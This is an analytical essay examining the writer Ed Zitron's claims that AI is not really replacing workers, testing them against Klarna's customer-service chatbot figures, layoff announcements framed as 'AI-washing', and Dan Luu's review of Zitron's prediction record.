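# Ed Zitron's skepticism of claims that AI is replacing workers

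## Who Ed Zitron is and what it means to say AI replaced a worker

Ed Zitron is an English writer, podcaster and publicist, and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry. He argues that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code from a prompt) is not capable enough to take over most people's jobs, and that many of the executives and journalists who believe otherwise do not understand the work those jobs involve. When jobs do disappear, he blames managers first, for sending the work offshore, adding it to the remaining staff's workload, or treating employees as a cost to cut.

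In *The Era Of The Business Idiot* (May 2025), Zitron granted that language models have some commercial uses but complained that they "just don't do enough".

### Career, outlets and interests

Zitron started as a games journalist in London and wrote for the magazine PC Zone until about 2008. By then he was also working in public relations. He founded his own agency, EZPR, in 2013 and has written two books about public relations. He started his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, in 2020, and it had more than 50,000 subscribers by February 2025. His podcast, Better Offline, began in early 2024 on the Cool Zone Media network. By 2026 CNBC and the BBC were inviting him on air to discuss the finances of the AI boom.

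The Daily Dot describes Zitron's firm, EZPR, as a media relations firm focused on consumer-tech startups, and Scientific American calls it a tech and business agency. So technology companies pay Zitron to get them press coverage while he writes about their industry. Belshaw, in *Anti-AI hyperbole*, was not surprised that the head of a tech PR firm would try to pop the AI bubble. But a publicist for startups would more naturally profit from hype than from its collapse, unless the notoriety itself brings in clients. After interviewing him, the podcaster Guy Kawasaki reported that Zitron keeps his personal writing separate from client work and takes on only clients he respects, which a reader could not check without the client list.

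The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, argues instead that the incentive comes from the audience, because anger drives engagement. He quotes Michał Zalewski, who thinks a provocative stance wins attention and eventually becomes a personal brand. Luu's evidence about Zitron's record is more damaging. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% both that year and the next. In January 2026 he said that AI models were basically the same as a year earlier, which was false. None of this shows whether a given firm cut jobs because of AI, but it is a good reason to check where Zitron's figures come from and to give little weight to his claims about what the software can do.

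### A distrust older than ChatGPT

Zitron was disputing executives' accounts of work before any of them attributed a layoff to a chatbot. In his July 2021 Atlantic essay, *Why Managers Fear a Remote-Work Future*, he argued that the office lets people seem productive by looking stressed at a desk or staying on the phone, while remote work leaves only their output to judge. He wrote that this might reveal that many managers "simply don't contribute to the bottom line", which would give them a reason they would never state for wanting everyone back. His example was Google's parent company, which was ordering most of its staff back to the office three days a week while one senior executive worked from New Zealand.

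Critics called the evidence anecdotal. The next day, in *It's Time To Make Management Justify The Physical Office*, Zitron answered largely with more of his own experience. He also made a demand he has repeated ever since, that reporters require chief executives to explain their claims in detail and stop printing words like "culture" and "collaboration" without examining them. He qualified the attack in *The Remote Debate Shows The Brittle State of Modern Management*, where he denied having said that management itself is unnecessary. Elsewhere he added that companies avoid building systems to measure productivity because the results would embarrass their best-paid people. If he is right about that, few firms could show what AI had done for their output even if they wanted to.

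McBride (2021), in *Does Remote Work Make It Obvious Who is Getting Work Done*, accepted that technology can flatten an organization but doubted that every workplace had realized this or taken advantage of it. The doubt is fair because Zitron generalizes from offices he has known and infers managers' motives from what they stand to lose.

In February 2023, Zitron set out a wider theory in *The Rot Economy*, which he used to explain mass layoffs. The title is his name for companies that put growth and share price ahead of their products and customers. He argued that investors reward hiring as a sign of expansion and firing as a sign of thrift, and that nobody is held responsible for the bad planning in between. Meta dismissed 11,000 people, Mark Zuckerberg promised a "year of efficiency", and the shares rose by a double-digit percentage although the company had lost $13.7 billion on its metaverse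 division. Microsoft laid off 1,000 people in 2020, hired 23,000 a year later and then laid off 10,000. Zitron predicted that the companies then cutting staff would all hire en masse again within a few years and then fire again.

ChatGPT was under three months old at the time, and he mentioned it only as part of Microsoft's search engine. The theory explained tech layoffs without reference to AI. Three months later, Zitron's *Absentee Capitalism* added that executives have become so removed from production that they know their own businesses only indirectly. That September, Gizmodo (2023) interviewed him about an op-ed jokingly proposing that companies replace their chief executives with AI. He also applied the growth theory to Google and Instagram on the podcast, in *The Rot Economy ft Robert Evans* (Zitron, 2024).

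These dates show that Zitron didn't invent his theory of bad management to explain away claims about AI. But a writer who has believed since 2021 that executives misdescribe work will also disbelieve an executive who is telling the truth. Whether AI replaced anyone has to be judged from the facts of each job cut.

### Four things "because of AI" can mean

Suppose an online furniture shop with 400 customer-support agents dismisses 100 of them and tells the press that AI was the reason. That announcement could describe four different events.

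One is substitution, in which a working AI system now does the job's tasks. The shop has been running a chatbot since spring. It settles 4,000 inquiries a day about deliveries and refunds, as many as 100 agents used to settle at 40 each, which leaves those agents with nothing to do.

In an anticipatory cut, by contrast, the shop doesn't have such a system yet. Its managers have seen a good demonstration and signed a contract, and they dismiss 100 people now because they expect the chatbot to handle the work by next year.

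In a funding cut, a company lays off workers to pay for AI. The shop might want $5 million a year for AI engineers and computing, and get it by cutting 100 support jobs that pay $50,000 each, even though nothing about the support desk has changed. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, distinguishes this from replacement by AI in the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026). He uses the example of Meta, where workers would be subsidizing their employer's bet on AI and no AI would be doing their jobs. The Work Forward, a newsletter about workplaces, similarly contrasts Oracle, which cut staff to pay for data centers, with the payments company Block, whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, pointed to AI's potential.

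The last possibility is AI-washing, which means blaming AI for a job cut that had other causes. In this case, the shop hired 100 more agents than it needed during the pandemic, orders have since fallen, and the finance director wanted to cut those jobs before anyone mentioned a chatbot. The term has spread well beyond Zitron. Zillman (2026) used it in Fortune, in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, the writer Brian Merchant pointed out that even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says many companies do it.

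A single announcement can combine several of these. If the chatbot takes over the work of 30 agents and the shop uses the occasion to cut 70 more, the claim that "AI replaced 100 workers" is true for only 30 of them.

Only large-scale substitution, in which AI does the work employees used to do, would count against Zitron's view of the technology. Companies may also cut jobs to cover the high cost of AI, or because managers expect it to do the work later. Zitron can accept that many such cuts happen without conceding that the software works.

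### Evidence that would tell them apart

The table sets out what an outsider should expect to find at the furniture shop in each case.

| | AI system on the day of the cut | Work afterwards | Rehiring or offshoring | The firm beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | In use, carrying about 100 agents' load | Same volume, quality holds | Little | No particular pattern |
| Anticipatory cut | None, or a pilot | Queues grow until the system arrives | Likely if the system disappoints | A vendor contract and a rollout plan |
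| Funding cut | None needed | Remaining staff absorb it, or service thins | Possible | AI spending rising fast |
| AI-washing | None, or a minor one | Volume had already fallen, or people elsewhere do it | Likely if the work still exists | Too many staff, weak sales or a savings target |

AI can replace a worker only if a system has been deployed, so the first things to establish are the date it went live and the number of inquiries it closes without human help. The number of conversations the chatbot began is not very useful, because the customer may have gone on to ask for a person.

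Volume and quality matter because a firm can dismiss 100 customer service agents and keep answering its customers by working the other 300 harder. Waiting times, repeat contacts and resignations over the following months would show whether it had done so. Gizmodo suspected something similar at Block, which offered retention money to staff who would presumably have to take on the extra work.

Rehiring is strong evidence that the work still needed people. It doesn't prove that anyone lied, because managers who sincerely but wrongly expected a chatbot to do the work will also end up rehiring. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that chief executives who credit AI are distracting from discrimination and from the conversion of jobs into gig work. A search for returning workers should therefore include contractors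 as well as people on the payroll.

Good profits do not rule out AI-washing. Block's gross profit was still growing when it cut jobs, which seems to count against an ordinary retrenchment, but Tech Brew (2026) noted that the company had tripled its headcount between 2019 and 2022. Zillman likewise describes companies that keep cutting jobs while profits rise. The more relevant figure is headcount relative to the amount of work.

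An anticipatory cut and AI-washing can look identical from outside for a year or more, because they differ in what managers believed. Budgets, pilot results and contracts from before the announcement are about the only evidence that can distinguish them.

### Who gains from naming AI

Companies have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI. In the University of Sydney article, Gal reports that AI-related stocks have supplied about 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. Gal reasons that investors look much more favorably on a firm adopting AI than on one sacking people because revenue fell or a strategy failed. Jezebel reported that Block's shares shot up after the company announced its job cuts. According to Gizmodo, Aaron Zamost, who once ran communications for Dorsey's company, wrote that the cut had more to do with proving Dorsey's "A.I. credentials" than with software doing the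 work.

The share price is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Meta's shares also jumped after the 11,000 dismissals that Zitron described in 2023, when the slogan was efficiency rather than AI. Investors may simply like layoffs, and isolating the value of the AI label would require comparing similar cuts announced with and without it. The label also frightens the staff who remain and invites scrutiny like that in Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026).

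When a customer lays off workers, the company that sold it AI gets free advertising. The layoff also helps the vendor set its price, because if the furniture shop says it saved $5 million a year, the vendor can ask the next shop for a good share of that. A layoff announcement makes rivals worry about falling behind, and that worry helps sell AI. Zitron cites an IBM study in which 64% of chief executives acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they understand the value. Altman's remark about AI-washing goes against AI companies' interest in such announcements, which lends it some credibility, although it also spares OpenAI some of the blame for the layoffs.

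Press coverage can add to the effect. In *The Dangers of “Vibe Reporting” About AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared two articles about the same Amazon announcement. Quartz strongly implied that AI was taking over the laid-off workers' tasks. CNBC reported that Amazon was trying to remove layers of management while investing heavily in AI, and traced the layoffs back to 2022.

Executives give a different account in surveys than they give to investors. In February 2026 Citrini Research published an imagined future in which AI makes masses of white-collar workers redundant, and stocks fell. On his podcast, in *Monologue*, Zitron (2026) objected that the piece never explains what the AI does, and cited a study of 6,000 chief executives in four countries, more than 80% of whom had detected no effect of AI on employment or productivity. In August Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of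 Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reported that more than 90% of executives saw no impact on employment. Zitron is an unlikely person to rely on the word of chief executives, but survey answers don't move share prices, which makes them better evidence than press releases. However, these figures are shares of firms, not of jobs. If nine companies in ten see no effect, the tenth may still have replaced a whole department with AI, as Klarna, the Swedish payments company, said it had begun to do with customer service.

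## Klarna's claims about AI customer service, 2022 to 2026

Klarna lets online shoppers pay later or in installments. It made its first big job cut in May 2022, before it had a chatbot, laying off about 10% of its staff. Its co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, tied the decision to investor sentiment. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Klarna began 2023 with steep losses, as Fortune (2024) reported, but a year later it was close to profit and reportedly preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange.

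### The hiring freeze

Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023. A year later Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg Television that headcount had fallen 22%, to 3,500. According to Fortune (2024), he said most of the drop came from not replacing people who left. Klarna had 4,500 employees before the freeze, and about 20% of its staff left each year, according to an interview that Fortune (2025) covered.

Those figures can explain the decline without any AI. If 20% of 4,500 employees leave in a year and nobody joins, 3,600 remain; if 22% leave, about 3,500 remain. Siemiatkowski described it much the same way: "By not hiring we're simply shrinking." The headcount therefore shows that Klarna froze hiring, but not why it did so or how the remaining staff coped.

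Klarna's customer service chatbot launched worldwide in late January 2024, after the hiring freeze had begun, so it can't have been doing the first jobs that Klarna left vacant. But Klarna had been working with OpenAI since 2023, and managers may have expected a lot from the technology. Ben's Bites' *How Klarna uses AI* quotes an anonymous former employee who wrote in December 2023 that Klarna was betting on AI to cut its headcount drastically. When someone left a team, they wrote, management told the others to "figure out how to use AI to make it work without them". If so, Klarna was cutting jobs by attrition in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. This is one anonymous account, but it fits what Siemiatkowski later said in public.

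He also told Bloomberg in December 2024 that about 200 people at Klarna, or 6% of the staff, were using AI for their core work. Headcount had fallen by about 1,000 that year. Klarna reported savings outside customer service, including about $10 million a year in marketing and fewer hours from its in-house lawyers. But $10 million would pay for only 100 employees at $100,000 each, so most of the reduction in staff needs another explanation, such as heavier workloads or work that Klarna decided it could do without.

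### Where the 700 agents came from

On February 27, 2024, Klarna announced that its chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the release, in which Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with people, that repeat inquiries had dropped 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected profit to improve by $40 million.

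The figure of 700 is the calculated number of full-time agents whose workload the system is supposed to handle. Klarna had not dismissed 700 employees. ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* reported a post on X in which Siemiatkowski said that about 3,000 agents had traditionally handled Klarna's customer service, most of them employed by outsourcing firms. Those firms had 200,000 employees in total, and he expected them to move the agents to other clients in the short term.

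Contractors don't appear in Klarna's headcount, so replacing 700 of them would not change the number of employees. The chatbot and the fall in headcount from 4,500 to 3,500 therefore involved mostly separate groups of people, although Klarna and the press often discussed them together. Slashdot's *Klarna Pivots Back To Humans After AI Experiment Fails* describes Klarna as having eliminated its customer service team in 2024, which is wrong if most of the team worked for other companies and thousands of them were still answering customers a year later.

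Klarna's release did not show how the company equated 2.3 million chats with the work of 700 agents. Those figures imply about 3,290 chats per agent per month. Over 21 eight-hour working days, that is 156 a day, or one every three minutes. But Klarna's own figure for human service was 11 minutes. At that rate, an agent who worked 160 hours a month and took one chat at a time would finish about 870, and Klarna would need around 2,600 agents to match the chatbot.

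The gap has an innocent explanation. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, points out that human agents handle several chats at once, and an agent handling four at a time would complete nearly 3,500 a month. The 11 minutes may also include time the customer spent waiting.

Siemiatkowski's figure of 3,000 agents provides another check on Klarna's claim that the chatbot did the work of 700. If every chat took the same effort and agents did nothing else, handling two-thirds of the chats would take 2,000 agents. Agents may have spent much of their time on phone calls and email, which could explain the difference. Otherwise, Klarna must have counted the chatbot's conversations as much less work than the rest. The other 2,300 agents would have had 1.15 million chats to handle, or 500 each, so one of their chats would equal more than six of the chatbot's. This calculation makes the claim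 look modest. It also suggests that the chatbot was mostly answering easy questions, such as whether a payment had gone through, which is Big Technology's example of what it does well. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, published days after the announcement, the engineer Gergely Orosz asked how revolutionary such a system really was.

In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* (2024), an interview by Klarna investor Sequoia Capital, Siemiatkowski attributed savings of about $40 million a year to replacing 700 full-time contractors. That comes to about $57,000 per contractor, which would be a lot if they were the "cheap overseas labor" that Going Concern's *Replace Your Employees With AI, Pay Later* took them to be. However, an outsourcing firm adds its own costs and profit to wages, and covering more than 35 languages around the clock is expensive.

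The release also left out how many of the 2.3 million conversations ended without a person stepping in. The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is some evidence that most customers got their answer, but Klarna measured the drop itself and had only a month of data.

### Recruiting people again

Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski told the Financial Times in August 2024 that Klarna had talked internally about shrinking to about 2,000 employees, with no deadline. By the end of the year he was claiming that AI could already do all the jobs that humans do.

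In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. He said its approach had led to "lower quality" because cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", and he wanted customers to know that they could always reach a human. Fortune (2025) and much of the press called the renewed hiring a reversal.

But the plan didn't amount to abandoning the chatbot. Klarna was testing what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which people log in from home and take customer service work when it suits them. Going Concern, drawing on Bloomberg's report, says Klarna eventually aimed to use these workers to replace "the few thousand human agents" it still outsourced.

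Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the chatbot was getting more work. He claimed it could now handle more complex problems and was "eating up into level-two support", the staff who take cases that the first line can't solve. In a later podcast interview, which CX Dive summarized, he described AI answering the easy questions while human help became a "VIP experience", with agents recruited from Klarna's own customers. He still planned to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long run.

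These statements are compatible, because a company can give a chatbot more inquiries and also find that it has spent too little on the people who handle the rest. But the admission undercuts Klarna's February 2024 claim that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, or at least suggests that Klarna had been comparing the chatbot with a human service it had already underfunded.

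CXM (2025) reported from Klarna's earnings call that by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, up 22% from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60 million. Klarna's active customers grew by 28% over 2025, so the chatbot may have gained work because more people were using Klarna, without taking a larger share of the work from human agents. *Klarna's AI-Driven Customer Service Strategy Faces Challenges* (Miller, 2026) gives different figures of about 800 agents' work and 1.3 million inquiries a month. If these are right, the chatbot now handles about 1,600 inquiries a month for each agent whose work it is said to do, half as many as in 2024. Either it is taking harder questions, as Siemiatkowski claimed, or Klarna has changed how it counts.

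### What Klarna reported in 2026

In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna (2026) told investors that since the end of 2022 revenue had grown 104% while headcount had fallen 49% and operating expenses 8%. Revenue per employee had reached $1.24 million. The company credited "AI-enabled productivity".

Attrition could again explain a fall in headcount of this size without AI. A company that loses 20% of its staff each year and replaces no one shrinks by 49% in three years. The exact match with Klarna's figure is partly luck, because the hiring freeze began only in late 2023.

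Revenue per employee can also rise without automation. The outsourced agents don't count as employees, so moving work to contractors raises the ratio just as automating it does. Klarna is also a bank, and lending can grow much faster than the staff needed to run it. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers its Swedish banking group, interest income rose 29% in a year while commission income, mostly fees from merchants, rose 8%. Operating expenses before credit losses rose 4% that year, largely because of exchange rates and the cost of paying staff in shares, which rose by two-thirds to SEK 1.5 billion. Some of what Klarna saved by shrinking went to the remaining employees, as it had promised them. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reported that pay had risen by nearly 50%.

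Munis also reported Siemiatkowski's forecast that Klarna would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, a reduction of about a third. The August 2024 target was the same but had no date. 2030 is surprisingly late, because attrition of 20% a year would take Klarna from 3,000 employees to below 2,000 within two years if it hired nobody. The forecast therefore implies that Klarna will keep recruiting or that far fewer people will leave.

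Klarna's later results concerned lending more than labor, and they do not show how many agents its chatbot has replaced. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1.042 billion and adjusted operating income of $91 million. In the accompanying statement, Siemiatkowski did not mention AI and named transaction margin, the revenue left after the direct costs of payments and loans, as the company's measure of progress. Third-quarter revenue was $1.01 billion, up from $903 million a year before. wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) noted that the loss had narrowed but that Klarna had missed profit forecasts and given a disappointing outlook.

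### Zitron's reading and Klarna's

Zitron seems to have said little about Klarna, although it is probably the most famous example of the kind of claim he disputes. *The Era Of The Business Idiot* came out in the same month as the news that Klarna was recruiting again, but doesn't mention the company. His view of the case therefore has to be inferred from his general argument that executives cut staff to please investors and know too little about the work to judge what software can do.

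One of his arguments about AI companies does bear on Klarna's savings. Zitron (2024) argued in *The Subprime AI Crisis*, an October podcast episode, that big technology companies were subsidizing generative AI and that customers would suffer when OpenAI and others charged what it cost. Klarna's chatbot runs on OpenAI's models, so a price rise would reduce the $40 million saving. But at 2.3 million conversations a month, that saving is about $1.45 per conversation. The cost of a short text exchange would have to rise by that much before Klarna lost the whole benefit, so the objection is weak for customer service chatbots, even if it is a good one for more expensive uses of AI.

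Zitron's theory of managers better explains how Klarna treated its employees. Klarna first cut jobs when investors turned cautious, then froze hiring before the chatbot was running, and announced a round-number staffing target while preparing to go public. Siemiatkowski conceded that Klarna had given cost too much weight when organizing customer service. The listing, completed in September 2025 at $40 a share, also gave the company, its shareholders and its employees a financial reason to exaggerate the story, though that doesn't make it false. Klarna issued 5 million new shares and raised $169 million after costs, while existing shareholders sold 29.3 million shares for almost $1.2 billion. Siemiatkowski had told employees that efficient use of AI would affect the value of their equity.

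The chatbot fits Klarna's account better. It was in use before the company made any claim for it, and it was answering customers who would otherwise have needed hundreds of people to serve them. Klarna also kept it after the "lower quality" admission and after the listing, when dropping an expensive failure would have been easier. The chatbot did replace workers, even though they were contractors, and it is a real exception to the idea that generative AI can't take over people's work. But the exception covers only routine questions in one department, while Siemiatkowski claimed that AI could do every job.

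Several of the best-known facts fit both readings. Successful automation could leave Klarna with a smaller staff and higher revenue, but so could a hiring freeze at a growing lender. Klarna's recruitment of human agents in 2025 could mean that it had cut too deeply, or that automating the easy questions let it afford better service for the difficult ones.

The most helpful figure would be the number of hours of outsourced support Klarna bought per customer before and after January 2024. Siemiatkowski mentioned about 3,000 agents in early 2024, and Bloomberg reported a "few thousand" outsourced agents in May 2025. Those figures are consistent with a loss of 700 agents or no loss at all. Even if the number of agents stayed the same, AI could have replaced some human work, because Klarna's customer base was growing and it might otherwise have needed more agents.

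## How Zitron explains job losses from AI he thinks does little

Zitron argues that people can lose their jobs to generative AI even if it can't do most people's jobs, because managers decide whom to dismiss and can be wrong about what the software does. He explained this in his May 2025 newsletter essay, *The Era Of The Business Idiot*. "Business Idiot" is his name for a manager or executive too far from the work to judge it.

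### From a distant boss to a lost job

Zitron thinks companies choose managers for looking and sounding the part, and that every promotion takes them further from customers and from the people who make the product. As in his Rot Economy theory, he blames the doctrine of putting shareholders first, which he associates with the economist Milton Friedman. He thinks it lets executives do well without understanding the product. In one of his examples, which doesn't involve AI, Tesla dismissed the staff of its charging network, then hired people back after discovering that it needed them.

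In Zitron's account, generative AI contributes to job losses because it "does an impression of somebody doing a job". Most jobs produce something a distant manager can see, such as a report, but also involve a lot of work the manager can't see. The journalist Ezra Klein talked on a podcast about replacing his researchers' work with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes reports from online sources. Zitron objected that researchers also learn about the subject as they work, which is how they reach a conclusion.

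An executive who sees only the report may decide that the researcher is unnecessary. Zitron writes that AI can "sometimes" persuade "someone really stupid that doesn't understand what you do" to let you go. The work the executive never saw then goes undone or falls to somebody else.

The online furniture shop from earlier might employ ten people to write product descriptions. Its director watches a program write 50 fluent ones in a minute and dismisses eight of the writers. But the writers also phoned factories to check measurements, which nobody had listed as part of their job. Three months later, customers are returning sofas that don't fit through the door, and warehouse staff spend their afternoons correcting the website. AI caused eight job losses even though it couldn't do the job, so Zitron's two claims are consistent.

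Zitron's evidence that executives decide this way is mostly anecdotal. He says Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, played with ChatGPT around a boardroom table when it came out and told his executives to put AI into everything. McDermott had earlier promised that ServiceNow could help customers build a shopping mall in the metaverse, and Zitron couldn't find any such product. The story suggests that McDermott is easily impressed, but deciding what to sell is different from deciding to dismiss the people whose work the product is supposed to do.

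Zitron has better evidence for his complaint that language models have some uses but "just don't do enough". In the IBM survey of chief executives that he cites, only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return, and Johnson & Johnson found that 10 to 15% of its uses of AI produced about 80% of the value. These figures support his view of the average project, but a company could still replace a whole department with AI if one of its few successful projects were in customer service.

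Zitron blames the loss of entry-level jobs mostly on offshoring and on heavier workloads for senior staff, though he says some managers see AI as another way to cut those jobs.

Zitron called Meta's claim that its layoffs targeted low performers "a big fat lie". He thought Meta needed to save money after spending heavily on AI and the metaverse. By Luu's figures, Meta's operating profit rose 48% in 2024, to $69 billion, so the company was hardly struggling. But Zitron put its capital spending for 2025 at $72 billion, so a wish to save on wages is plausible. In that case, the layoffs would have helped fund the spending, and Meta would have given a false reason for them, this time without mentioning AI. However, Zitron offered no evidence about how Meta chose whom to lay off, and a company that wants to save money might well start with the staff it rates lowest.

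A few months later, in *How To Argue With An AI Booster*, Zitron took a harder line. He relied on an MIT report that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, although he suspected its publishers of seeking publicity, and concluded that AI "isn't replacing anyone". He may have meant only that AI wasn't doing anyone's work. If he meant that nobody had lost a job over it, the conclusion doesn't follow, because on his own theory managers who misjudge the software could be dismissing people at the same firms where it returns nothing.

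### Translators, artists and copywriters

By 2026 Zitron accepted that some people had lost work to AI. In a podcast interview that summer he named translators, transcribers and art directors. But he said their bosses regard the work as cheap, don't care about the quality, and would otherwise have sent it to low-paid workers in poorer countries. He called this "a digital globalization" and still denied that AI was disrupting white-collar work in general.

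This is a bigger concession than he makes it sound. Long before ChatGPT, companies could hire cheap translators abroad over the internet, and clients who didn't care about quality had good reason to. Translators who still had work in 2022 had presumably kept it because their clients preferred them to the cheaper ones abroad. If those clients then switched to AI, either it was good enough for them or something else had changed.

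Brian Merchant, who has collected translators' accounts of losing work, suggests that managers now treat talk of powerful AI as permission to cut or degrade jobs they might otherwise have left alone. He admits that his sample is small. Unlike the Business Idiot argument, his explanation allows that managers may know the result will be worse.

Merchant has also published accounts from 12 copywriters (Willison, 2025). One now edits AI drafts at a steep discount because "most of the work is already done". This fits Zitron's view that the software can't do the job alone. But if clients get acceptable copy for a much smaller fee, AI has taken over much of the writing and the copywriter has lost income. Such a freelancer may never appear in a count of layoffs. Merchant was collecting stories under the title *AI Killed My Job*, so the accounts can't show how common this is.

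Zitron also repeats his objection that AI is subsidized, which is as weak for translation as it was for Klarna's chatbot. A 1,000-word text is about 1,300 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies bill for. Reading it and writing a translation of similar length would take about 2,700 tokens, which would cost 13 cents even at $50 per million. If a human translator charges $100, the price of AI would have to rise more than 700-fold before the client stopped saving money. Checking the translation would take extra tokens, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

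### What should happen after the cuts

If Zitron is right, these cuts should lead to falling quality, rehiring, or extra work for people out of sight.

There is some evidence for Zitron's claim that managers are acting on a belief about the software. Jezebel cites the consulting firm Forrester, which found that 55% of employers regretted laying people off because of AI. Forrester also predicted that much of the work would go to low-paid workers, some of them offshore. In a Harvard Business Review survey of 1,006 executives in December 2025, AI was behind some layoffs, but almost entirely because companies expected it to have an effect later.

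However, an employer might regret a layoff because morale collapsed or it cut the wrong team. If 55% had regrets, the other 45% either had none or wouldn't admit to them. Klarna did go back to recruiting people for customer service, but it kept its chatbot.

Zitron's account gets weaker the longer a smaller workforce keeps up the same output. An executive can miss a problem for a few months, but customers who keep getting the wrong refund will eventually complain or leave. Zitron could reply that the largest technology companies can let their products decay because customers have few alternatives, which is part of his Rot Economy theory. That is a fair reason not to treat steady revenue as proof that quality has held up.

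It also means he needs to measure quality directly. In the 2026 interview, he said that software from Google, Microsoft and Amazon had become worse as programmers used more AI. When pressed for evidence, he cited outages at GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, and at Amazon's cloud business, but conceded that the decline was hard to quantify beyond anecdotes. Outage records would be a good place to start, although heavier traffic can also cause outages.

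### Fooled, lying or afraid

Zitron opens the Business Idiot essay by calling Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, "either a liar or a specific kind of idiot". Bloomberg had reported that Nadella used at least ten custom AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their user, to prepare for meetings and do research. Zitron doubted that Nadella worked this way and thought Microsoft should fire him if he did.

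These explanations conflict when applied to a single executive's job cut, because nobody can believe that a chatbot will do the work and also know that it won't. But some executives may be fooled while others lie, and a seller may mislead a buyer, so both explanations can be right across a whole industry. Zitron describes Sam Altman of OpenAI as such a seller, who frightens powerful people with the idea of missing out on something they can't define.

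In Better Offline's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making w/ Nik Suresh* (2026), Zitron and Suresh, a consultant, discussed fear as another motive. An employee who questions AI can lose their job, and a consultant can lose a contract. The episode's summary compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person is better off going along whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if they all refused. An executive who goes along out of fear isn't fooled and might not be lying either.

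Zitron is hard to refute because these explanations cover so many cases. If service deteriorates after a job cut, he can say the managers were fooled. If the company had no working system, he can say they were lying. If the system works well enough for customers, as it apparently does for some translation, he can say the boss never cared about quality and would have sent the work abroad anyway. Any of these could be true of a particular company, but he needs evidence from that company to choose among them.

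A fair test of Zitron's view would be a company that had its AI running before it cut jobs. If outside measurements showed its errors and waiting times holding steady for two or three years, with no extra work for contractors or the remaining staff, Zitron should accept that AI had replaced the workers. It shouldn't matter that the company might have offshored the jobs instead, because almost any job done at a computer could be offshored.

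The label "Business Idiot" can also make his theory harder to disprove. Clara Shih led the launch of Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent platform, which Zitron calls "boring and insane", and then went to Meta to build and run its business AI group. Platformer reports that she saw agents there reduce what a product development process needed from researchers, designers, product managers and three kinds of engineers to one or two people and a prototype. She began taking down entry-level job postings because she no longer thought she needed the people.

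Shih was running a team that built agents, so she had direct experience of them. She also had a professional stake in them, and a prototype is not a finished product. But if believing in AI proved that a manager doesn't understand the work, no manager's belief in it could ever count as evidence against Zitron.

### Whether AI really does so little

The argument so far depends on Zitron's low opinion of the software being right, and his record on that subject is poor. In 2026 Luu reviewed his predictions. He asked ChatGPT for a list without favoring correct or incorrect ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts. He excluded predictions that were untestable or almost certain to come true, and scored only those with known outcomes. He concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything. For instance, Zitron had written that Google's chief executive should lose his job for forecasting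 500 million users of its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year, but Gemini reached 750 million.

An AI chose the review's sample, and Luu judged it alone, on four hours' sleep, and expected to make mistakes. A reader found that he had probably mistaken a vague remark about GPT-4.5 for one about GPT-5. Luu also left out Zitron's forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because he thought it too safe to count. OpenAI did raise the money. Luu reports several defenses from Zitron's readers, such as that Zitron is merely early, but no reply from Zitron.

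Many of the forecasts that Luu discusses concern companies' growth, users or sale prices, and someone could get all of those wrong and still be right about layoffs. Luu's criticism of Zitron's argument about errors is more relevant to layoffs. In 2024 Zitron argued that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, were about as rare as they would ever be, so the models had reached their limit. Luu answers that a computer can test AI-written code and send it back to the model until it passes, so fewer of the model's mistakes remain in the finished code.

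In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Moving its roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Luu describes a smaller project of his own, a new engine for finding patterns in text, which he used to speed up an existing search program. The project took minutes of his time, and he estimates that it would once have cost at least $1 million.

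In the 2026 interview Zitron complained that he hears law firm partners praise AI but never the associates who do the grunt work. By that standard, Sumner and Luu are the right people to ask about programming. Zitron accepts that language models have uses in coding, but work on this scale is much more than his general verdict implies they can do. Neither project shows that anyone lost a job, though, since perhaps nobody would have paid for either at the old price.

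Zitron's recent argument is more about money. In Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic*, he argued that AI has no real return on investment, that subscriptions hide its true cost and that companies such as Uber are already pulling back. But an expensive system can still replace a worker who costs more.

Evidence from Google DeepMind supports him better. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. So even at a leading AI lab, AI seldom did a programmer's work without help.

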